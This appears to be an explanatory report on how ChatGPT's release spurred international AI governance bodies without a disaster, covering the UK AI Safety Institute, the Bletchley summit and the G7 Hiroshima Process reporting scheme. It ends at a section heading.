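# ChatGPT's release and the founding of international AI institutions without a disaster

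## What does it mean to say that ChatGPT triggered international institutions?

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT answers typed questions in fluent prose using a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Within two months it had about 100 million users. OpenAI had sold software developers access to similar models since 2020, so specialists knew roughly what to expect, but most ministers and voters did not. The release involved no disaster, but it was a capability shock, meaning a sudden public demonstration that AI can do more than most people and governments had assumed.

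Over the next two years governments founded institutes to test AI models, began a series of summits and opened a process on advanced AI in the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call the release a watershed that set off a "tsunami of policy initiatives". The main international steps came in this order:

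- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: G7 leaders, meeting in Japan, begin the Hiroshima Process, the group's work on advanced AI.
- October 2023: The G7 publishes guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announce an AI safety institute, a technical government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate.
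- May 2024: South Korea and Britain hold the second summit, in Seoul.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opens a binding convention on AI for signature. The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which starts work on a UN scientific panel on AI.
- November 2024: The institutes launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network).

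AI had caused no catastrophe before or during those two years. This counts against a common view that international safety bodies are created in response to disasters.

### The claim that safety bodies follow disasters

On one view, governments build international institutions only after something has gone badly wrong, because the danger is abstract until then, states compete, and the industry has reasons to resist. Researchers at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, think that a significant disruption will probably have to come before governments can break the deadlock on global AI governance. They cite Chernobyl, the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as precedents. People who work on AI risk often speak instead of a warning shot, an event short of global catastrophe that makes an extreme future risk believable to governments and the public.

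Chatham House's claim is narrower than the slogan because it concerns binding and durable governance. The same researchers recommend that governments invest in AI safety institutes before a crisis, so that they are ready when one comes. The existence of the institutes alone therefore does not contradict the claim.

Four historical cases usually carry the argument.

Aviation is the oldest example. In late 1944 delegates from 54 states met in Chicago, and 52 states had signed the convention that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) by 7 December. No air disaster prompted the meeting. In its invitation of 11 September 1944, which ICAO reproduces, the US government cited the approaching defeat of Germany and the urgent need to settle peacetime air routes. It listed safety standards as one item among several, along with transit rights, fares and subsidies. In its own history,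 ICAO also writes that the war sped up the development of the aeroplane and left a large transport network that states could not easily turn to civilian use. By that account, states created ICAO more because aviation had developed faster than its rules than because of crashes.

Banking fits much better. In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt failed in West Germany and Franklin National Bank failed in the United States. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich industrial countries, created what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, links the committee's founding to the Herstatt failure in its *History of the Basel Committee*. Charles Goodhart, a historian of the committee's early years, also writes that the governors were mainly concerned with the Herstatt collapse and the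 turmoil it caused in currency markets.

A Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. That September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) met in special session and adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. The notification convention came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) lists 136 parties to it.

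The last case is SARS, the respiratory disease that spread between countries in 2002 and 2003. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted new International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report dangerous outbreaks. But *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) dates the start of the revision to 1995, after a resurgence of infectious disease had exposed the weakness of the old rules. SARS sped up the revision. In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group to prepare the regulations for adoption in 2005, according to *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* by Mary Whelan, who chaired the group. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, an article on the decade after SARS, also lists the outbreak as adding urgency to completing the revision.

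Taken together, the four cases support the slogan weakly. In only one of them, banking, did governments found a new international body because of a disaster. ICAO was new but had no air disaster behind it. After Chernobyl governments gave new tasks to an agency that dated from 1957, and the health regulations replaced older ones that WHO already administered. (Nuclear plant operators did found an association of their own after Chernobyl, but that is an industry body.)

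The choice of examples is also a problem, because a list of institutions that followed disasters leaves out the disasters that led to no institution. COVID-19, for example, killed more than 7 million people by official count, but Chatham House researchers judge that it produced few or no lasting international mechanisms for dealing with similar threats.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have a more careful account of what shocks do. Much of it goes back to John Kingdon, who interviewed people in American health and transport policy and published his framework in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework as dividing policy-making into three largely separate streams. The first is problems, which compete for officials' attention. The second is proposals, which experts and advocates develop whether or not anyone in power is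 asking for them. The third is politics, which includes who governs, what interest groups want, and how politicians read the public mood.

Change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window, a short period in which unusual decisions become possible. Someone still has to bring the three streams together. Kingdon called this person or group a policy entrepreneur, who keeps a proposal ready and pushes it when the window opens.

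A window can open because of a focusing event, which is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly in the 1990s, when he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for the book *After Disaster*. Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, it harms or reveals possible harm to a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will change anything.

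Many events that draw public attention do not change policy. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy. When a subject is already bitterly contested, each side uses the event to promote its own interpretation of the problem. Single events also tend to have less effect on policy than a series of them.

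ChatGPT's release was sudden, at least to outsiders, and people inside and outside government learned of it at about the same time. It fits the other criteria less clearly. The release itself injured nobody, and whether it revealed possible harm depended on what one already believed about AI. Any such harm also had no obvious location, since a general-purpose chatbot doesn't threaten one particular place.

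Kingdon's looser notion of a symbol suits ChatGPT better. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive medical imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of American health care. Kingdon thought such symbols reinforce "something already taking place" rather than start it. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, would drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event, and argues that technological changes that look sudden have tended to build up over time. If ChatGPT was a symbol in Kingdon's sense, it may have made existing concern easier to act on without creating it, and any claim that ChatGPT caused the institutions to be founded would need to account for that earlier concern.

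Scholars who do apply the vocabulary to ChatGPT reach quite different conclusions. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat its launch as a focusing event that further concentrated power in large technology companies. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, studies the same months in Britain and finds that a sense of crisis, and talk of a threat to humanity, moved the government to change its approach. Both may be right. Nobody has to argue that something failed after a reactor explosion, but after ChatGPT's release people first had to argue about whether there was a problem at all, and many governments saw an industry they wanted to attract. Such a shock would probably help inexpensive, non-binding proposals, such as testing, research and regular meetings, well before it helped a treaty that imposes duties.

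### Three claims that need separate tests

To say that ChatGPT triggered international institutions is to make three claims at once.

One meaning is that international bodies formed although no disaster had happened. Dates and founding documents can show whether this is true, as long as it is clear what counts as an international body.

Another possible meaning is that ChatGPT caused these institutions to form. This implies that without the release, governments would not have founded them at about the same time and in about the same shape. The order of events cannot establish that. Better evidence would be what the founders said and wrote at the time, which proposals and negotiations already existed in November 2022, and whether other leaps in AI capability had a similar effect. Before the release, the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's body for education, science and culture, had adopted recommendations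 on AI, and Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, had urged people worried about catastrophic AI risk to study how policy gets made. ChatGPT may instead have changed the pace of work that had already begun, as SARS did with the revision of the health regulations.

Birkland's rule of thumb is to look for an event's effects in the two years after it, which for ChatGPT means up to November 2024, though some effects take much longer.

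The remaining claim is that the bodies lasted and mattered. The founding of the AI safety institutes shows that governments can create such bodies without a catastrophe. Proving that the world need not wait for one would also require evidence that these bodies can restrain a state or a company, and a meeting of ministers at a summit doesn't provide it.

### What kind of institution?

The word "institution" covers arrangements that involve very different commitments from governments. A national body belongs to one government, which pays for it and can close it or change its task. The AI safety institutes are national bodies, even if they work closely with foreign partners. A network connects national bodies that have agreed to cooperate, and it usually has little money or legal status of its own. A forum is a recurring meeting of governments, such as the G7 or the AI summits. It usually produces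 a statement, and the host changes each time. An international organisation, such as ICAO or the IAEA, is based on a treaty and has member states, a budget and a permanent staff, called a secretariat.

The Basel Committee, a standing committee of central banks and supervisors with no founding treaty, is somewhere between a network and a forum. A convention is a set of obligations and need not set up a body.

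These differences affect what counts as an achievement, because some kinds of institution are easier to create than others. A single cabinet can create a national institute with its own money. An international organisation needs states to ratify its treaty, which is why ICAO formally began only in April 1947, more than two years after the Chicago conference. A provisional body operated in the meantime. Most of what followed ChatGPT's release, up to November 2024, was of the kinds that are easier to create.

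Institutions that are easier to set up are not necessarily worse. Kerry and colleagues argue that overlapping networks suit a fast-moving technology better than a central regulator modelled on the IAEA, an idea that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman have both supported. Kerry and colleagues see some duplication as useful because other efforts can carry on when one fails. The risk with overlapping networks is that each participant can leave the difficult work to the others.

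### Signs of durability and substance

Durability means that a body keeps its members, budget, mandate and activity when governments and public attention change. Substance means that it has staff, powers or obligations that change what states or companies do. An outsider can find evidence of both, but not in a founding statement.

| Sign | What to look for | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money for several years, renewed after a change of government | Durability |
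| Secretariat | A permanent office that keeps work going between meetings | Durability |
| Membership | States that join, stay or leave, and whether the leading AI powers belong | Durability |
| Staff | Full-time employees with the technical skill the task needs | Both |
| Legal force | A legal duty on states or companies, with a consequence for breaking it | Substance |
| Access to models | Whether developers let the body test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before release, and whether they can refuse | Substance |
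| Changed conduct | Something a state or company did, delayed or dropped because of the body | Substance |

Changed conduct is the most important sign and the hardest to establish, because companies rarely explain what they would otherwise have done. People rely too much on legal force because it is easier to see.

The health regulations show why. The 1969 version stayed in place for 36 years, but Baker and Fidler judge that it had lost its effectiveness and relevance by the mid-1990s, if not earlier. Governments often failed to report outbreaks because they feared for their trade and tourism. The replacement has been legally binding on states since 2007. Even so, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012) reports that several countries restricted travel and trade during the 2009–10 influenza pandemic in ways that WHO had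 not recommended, although some relented after WHO contacted them.

By contrast, the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force under the *Basel Committee Charter*, and it relies on its members' commitments. It began with the modest task of helping central bank governors with surveillance and the exchange of information, as the BIS announced in *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries and of Switzerland* (1975). Governments have asked for something similar from the AI safety institutes. In 1988 the committee called for banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and by the BIS's account virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced the rule. The committee took this step thirteen years after its first meeting, whereas the oldest AI safety institute, the British one, turned three in November 2026.

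## How did Britain get from a chatbot to the Bletchley summit?

The British AI Safety Institute grew out of a plan to help Britain compete. For about five months after ChatGPT's release, ministers treated large language models mainly as an industry in which Britain was falling behind. Safety became the main theme only in May and June 2023, as AI researchers and company heads publicly warned that the technology could endanger humanity.

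### Language models as an industry

The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, wanted a national programme on language models. In a memo drafted in December 2022, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, the council warned that without one Britain risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". It also listed dangers, such as bias, disinformation by hostile states and automated cyberattacks, but it did not suggest that AI might threaten humanity. The memo cited GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, as its example of recent progress and did not mention ChatGPT. The council had probably reached its view before the chatbot appeared.

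In March 2023 ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in an update to Britain's foreign and security strategy. Foundation models are large AI models that can be adapted to many tasks, and language models are the best-known kind. Tech Monitor, a trade news site, reported that technology secretary Michelle Donelan cited ChatGPT's success when explaining the taskforce. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's new agency for ambitious research, was to lead it and report on how the models could help the economy and create jobs. GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, came out in the same week, which was too late for it to have prompted the plan.

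ChatGPT was not the only influence on the taskforce. In November 2023 an official, Lizzie Greenhalgh, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that the insights of the AI Council and others had driven the taskforce's creation (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had also been pressing for a "sovereign" AI capability for about a year.

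On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, which existing regulators would apply in their own sectors without any new law. The government judged specific action on foundation models "premature" because it could stifle innovation. Most of this approach was older than ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces it to a policy paper of July 2022 and to earlier attempts to use Britain's freedom from EU rules.

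The government mentioned extreme risks only briefly in the white paper. It gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a new central unit to monitor. It also raised the possibility of requiring developers to report the computing power they use to train models above a certain size. So officials had heard the argument for catastrophic risk by March, but had not made it a priority.

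At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a British technology investor, Ian Hogarth. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, soon cited the letter in a parliamentary debate to argue that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation".

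The taskforce got its money on 24 April, still with an economic purpose. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government named ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology and said it would spend the money on infrastructure and buying AI for public services. It also promised work on safety, mainly to win the trust of businesses and the public so that more of them would use AI. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and had it report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. This structure turned out to matter more than the original purpose, because the Prime Minister could redirect a small, funded team within weeks.

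### The Prime Minister meets the companies

On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the joint statement the UK government published that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three company heads agreed to work with the taskforce.

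TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This sounds like the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, but the Center did not publish it until 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or TIME's sources may have combined two conversations. The official statement is firmer evidence, and it shows that existential threats were discussed in Downing Street before the Center published its statement.

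It is less clear who first proposed a summit. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three company heads argued Britain could lead one. In TIME's version, Sunak invited them to a summit Britain was already planning. In 2018, five years before Sunak took up the idea, a House of Lords committee had recommended holding a global summit in London on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019, but nothing came of it.

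Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Joe Biden in Washington. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited talks among G7 leaders in Hiroshima, Sunak's meeting with the three companies, and the previous week's warning by "dozens of leading experts" that AI could endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. It did not mention ChatGPT. The government also argued that leaving the EU let Britain act faster, and it welcomed the decision by Palantir, an American software company, to put its European headquarters for AI in Britain.

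The documents therefore connect ChatGPT directly with the taskforce, and the extinction statement with the summit. Any link between ChatGPT and the summit is indirect. Perrigo (2023) describes one in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reporting that ChatGPT's popularity pushed policymakers to consider regulation and gave new life to a niche school of thought that saw AI as an existential risk.

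### From competitiveness to safety

On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TIME reports that his staff had negotiated the wording but not the technical details. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run it. The companies refused because weights are their most valuable property and other governments might demand them too. Britain dropped the request once officials realised they could run the tests they wanted by typing questions to the models.

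Officials also worried that companies could watch the government's tests and adjust their models to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They could, for example, ask about a harmless virus to find out what a model might be able to do with a dangerous one. No other government had this kind of access at the time, but Britain got it only on terms the companies accepted.

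Hogarth became the taskforce's chair on 18 June. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government made safety research before the summit a key focus of the taskforce's work. Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. He had also publicly urged caution in the race to build artificial general intelligence and signed the pause letter. Because he held stakes in AI companies, the terms of his appointment required him to sell his personal holdings in firms that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

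Not all of the government's advisers agreed with the new direction. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and member of the AI Council, wrote to the technology secretary in June to support the white paper's plan to strengthen existing regulators. He warned against "being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". In *What's the rush*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected that the most important decisions on AI were now being made outside the regulatory system the white paper relied on.

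In November 2023, Jonathan Camrose, the minister for AI, conceded to the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the government's emphasis had changed. He said the white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety in its tone, though not in its content. He thought innovation and safety had never been opposed, since people will not adopt AI that they don't trust.

On 7 September ministers renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Camrose said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. Its new advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. It also included the director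 of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Clifford was now both the Prime Minister's representative for the summit and the board's vice-chair, so that one person could coordinate the diplomacy and the research.

The hardest diplomatic choice was whether to invite China. Some Conservative MPs opposed an invitation, and Sunak's team was not sure Beijing would accept one. But the team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, and Sunak sent the invitation.

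A week before the summit, on 26 October, Sunak argued at the Royal Society that governments should not leave AI companies "marking their own homework", but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The result was a government body that would test models but have no legal power over the companies that made them.

### What Bletchley produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War.

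| Outcome | Who was behind it | Decision or statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Statement, with no duties or penalties |
| Testing of new models before and after release | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, without China | Mostly a statement of plans |
| British AI Safety Institute | Britain | Decision, with money and staff |
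| American AI Safety Institute | United States | Decision by Washington, announced alongside the summit |
| Report on the state of the science | Britain, with Bengio as chair | Decision to commission a report |
| Further summits | South Korea and France as hosts | Decision to meet again, with the content left open |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published on the summit's first day, 28 governments agreed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of keeping AI under human control. Eight months earlier, in March, a British white paper had mentioned this kind of risk only in passing. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

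The signatories promised much less than they acknowledged. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies, which they recognised might differ between countries. They qualified their undertakings five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They set no limits on what companies may build, and the only date in the text appears in their hope of "meeting again in 2024".

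China's signature was still the main diplomatic surprise. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk signed by all the leading AI nations. But the text did not oblige China to do anything, and China did not take part on the second day, when the discussion turned to testing.

*Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair that the UK government published at the end of the summit, sets out the testing arrangement. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. The participants agreed that models need tests for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and recognised that working together on these tests is important. The governments "will plan to" develop shared methods and exchange staff. The statement does not require companies to hand over models or to delay those that fail.

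Sunak presented this as a landmark agreement but, as Perrigo noted at the time, did not explain how it went beyond the access that three of the same companies had promised in June. Some accounts also overstated how many governments took part. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) says all 28 jointly committed to testing before release, but the chair's statement lists only ten countries and the EU.

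Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which already had researchers, a chair and money. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the institute's purposes were to test frontier models, to do and support basic safety research, and to share information at home and abroad. He put its budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in all, as long as it could show that it added value. The British government could make these choices alone, and it had made most of them before the delegates arrived.

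The American institute came from a separate process. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November in a speech at the US embassy in London. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* explains that the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for measurement and standards, and would turn the agency's existing guidance on AI risk into practical tests and rules of thumb for other parts of government. The British institute had the bolder aim of advancing the world's knowledge of AI safety by testing new models.

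Two days before Harris spoke, Biden had signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. It was the most forceful measure of the week, and it was not a product of the summit. Some British commentators thought the Americans had upstaged Sunak. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, suggested instead in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had given Washington a deadline. The timing fits his suggestion, but it doesn't show that the order would have come later or been weaker without Bletchley.

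The summit also commissioned a report on the state of the science of advanced AI. Bengio agreed to chair it, and Britain provided the secretariat. According to Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an international advisory panel modelled on the UN's climate panel was to support the work. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, mostly virtual summit about six months later, and France a full one after that. On the first day South Korea's science minister had called for an international AI organisation under the UN, but the governments did not take this up.

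Several of these outcomes had backers outside government. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes that its staff had argued for the expert panel and for testing before release, and had helped sketch an AI institute. He had an interest in claiming credit. Even so, people like Cuéllar, Clifford and Hogarth were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense.

### The criticism at the time

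Some critics thought the guest list was too narrow. Only a little over a hundred people took part, and Vidushi Marda, a delegate from Bangalore with the nonprofit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups came from the United States and Britain if this was a global conversation. She told Perrigo that even people in the room could not see how the important decisions were made. Martin accepted that the conversation needed to be much bigger, and expected countries such as India, Nigeria and Brazil to demand a greater say. But he argued that a larger and better summit had never been an option, and that leaving out China would not have slowed Chinese AI.

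A fairly broad group of governments signed the declaration, including those of Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia and Chile. The criticism applies better to the second day. All ten countries in the testing arrangement are rich, and developing countries appear in the chair's statement only as partners that the others might help to build testing capacity.

Others objected to the influence of AI companies. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group, spoke of "complete industry capture" and feared regulation that would entrench the largest firms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, thought Sunak was using Bletchley's wartime reputation to get close to the American AI industry. After the summit, Sunak interviewed Musk in public. Gill thought the summit was otherwise a success but found the conversation "oddly deferential".

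Martin replied that the government could not make progress without the companies spending billions on the technology, and had struck a reasonable balance. The best evidence for the critics, though less visible than the Musk interview, came after the companies refused to hand over their weights. British officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them, because the institute depended on their goodwill for access to carry out its tests.

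Some also questioned how likely the speculative risks were. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that limits on energy and water made the existential scenario less likely. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, said there was no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed significant catastrophic harm, though he thought the industry might have to consider a pause within five years. Martin compared the debate to cybersecurity, where he argued that governments had once prepared for a digital Pearl Harbor that never came and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and foreign states steal data and disrupt public services every day.

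Defenders could point out that the declaration covers bias, privacy and deceptive content as well as catastrophic harm. Kak welcomed what looked like a late addition of nearer risks to the agenda. Cuéllar argued that the next generation of models, perhaps trained with ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, could soon bring new dangers, so governments needed to prepare before the evidence was complete. Martin himself thought that even the strongest optimists would accept some monitoring of existential risk. The disagreement was mainly about how much effort it deserved, and the summit did not settle that.

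Critics also complained that Sunak had described a grave danger and then done little about it at home. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. In February 2024 the government predicted that every country would eventually want mandatory measures for such systems, but it kept its existing approach for the time being. Labour won power that July after promising binding regulation, and Kyle became technology secretary. Ritchie and colleagues found that the new government had still not kept its promise a year later.

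## What did the G7's Hiroshima Process set up, and is it still working?

The Hiroshima Process produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and a scheme in which companies publish accounts of how they manage risk. All of it is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the accounts are true. The process has continued through three changes of G7 presidency, and more organisations took part in 2026 than in 2025.

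### Why the G7 took up AI

The G7 presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it shapes the agenda. Japan held it in 2023. G7 digital ministers discussed AI governance at the end of April, and three weeks later the leaders discussed generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) at their summit in Hiroshima.

AI was a minor item in the G7 leaders' communiqué of 20 May 2023, which opened with Ukraine and nuclear disarmament (G7, 2023). The leaders said governments needed to take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI immediately because it was becoming more prominent across countries and sectors. They told ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions by the end of the year.

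Reporters at the summit named ChatGPT, although the leaders did not. Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023) mentions it first among the tools that had caused both delight and alarm, and describes a working group on issues "from copyright to disinformation". Human extinction, which came to dominate the British debate a few days later, was not one of the group's main concerns. The G7 was reacting to products that millions of people already used, so its connection to ChatGPT is more direct than the Bletchley summit's.

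In September the G7's digital ministers focused the work on foundation models and generative AI, and endorsed an OECD review of the risks and opportunities (G7, 2023). On 30 October, two days before Bletchley and on the day Biden signed his executive order, the leaders welcomed 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct. Their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) put the "innovative opportunities" of advanced AI first and the need to manage its risks second. On 1 December ministers adopted a wider policy package that included principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, as well as for its developers.

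### What the code means for a company

The principles are general statements. The code turns them into 11 actions, which the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* presents as "voluntary guidance" for companies to apply according to the level of risk. Three of the actions give an idea of the detail:

- **Managing risk.** A company should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, both before and after release. It chooses its own tests and decides for itself what result is good enough.
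- **Public reporting.** It should publish what its systems can and cannot do, and how people use and misuse them, as Tech Newsday's *G7 to agree on code of conduct for AI developers* summarises the action.
- **Sharing information.** It should share evaluation reports, safety and security risks, and any dangerous capabilities it finds with other developers, governments and researchers.

Sharing information is probably the most demanding of the three, since a company would be telling rivals and officials about its own product's weaknesses. But the G7 set no deadline for sharing this information and no penalty for withholding it.

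Companies were also slow to endorse the code. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) notes that the companies which made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had not explicitly endorsed it. More than a year after the G7 published the code, outsiders had no systematic way to tell who followed it.

### How the reporting scheme works

Italy took up this problem during its 2024 G7 presidency. In March, G7 ministers meeting in Trento promised to develop a way to monitor how companies applied the code, and the G7 then gave the task to the OECD, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the finished scheme on 7 February 2025.

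*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports. It describes 39 questions in seven sections, on evaluating risks, security, transparency, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits. Many of the questions were about whether an organisation did a certain thing, with room to explain how. There was no page limit.

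Developers and deployers of advanced AI can answer. They must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an older group of governments), or that has adopted the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI.

The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is eligible, it has answered every question and its links work. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", but they may privately ask for supporting information.

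Reporting is voluntary, and the only penalty is removal from the OECD's web page of participants, so a company that never reports faces none. A participant can be removed if it goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, or turns out to have acted against what it reported.

It is less clear who reads the answers. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven of them Japanese and four American. Some wrote for international bodies such as the OECD, others for regulators, business customers or the general public, and many found the exercise useful mainly to their own colleagues. Several said that people inside and outside their companies did not yet understand why the scheme mattered. In a survey by Bogen and colleagues with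 110 responses, about half of the respondents knew of the scheme but not in detail. The survey recruited respondents through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists, so awareness among the wider public is presumably much lower.

### Who has reported

Thirteen companies had pledged to take part by the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen reported in 2025, though Amazon did so only at the end of October, six months after the first deadline. The OECD's public list shows 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, up to 19 November.

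| Country of the organisation | Reports for 2025 | Reports for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for the whole increase. No French organisation reported in 2025, and ten did in 2026, the year France held the G7 presidency. Japan, which founded the process, supplied the most reports in the first round. Participation seems to depend a good deal on governments encouraging their own companies. The presidency passes to the United States in 2027.

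By 19 November, 16 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again. The 2025 reports from the other nine, which include Amazon and SoftBank, are now more than a year old. Both companies were among more than 50 organisations that the OECD (2026) named in May as having pledged to report under a revised questionnaire. Fewer than half of those had reported by 19 November. The French developer Mistral AI had also pledged to report but had not yet done so.

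OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported in both years, so the scheme covers several leading developers. Meta helped design the questionnaire but has never answered it, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer has taken part. Although the G7 wrote the code for "the most advanced AI systems", the participants also include the Paris transport operator RATP, a French marketplace for freelancers and a preparatory school in South Korea.

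### Later presidencies and the Friends Group

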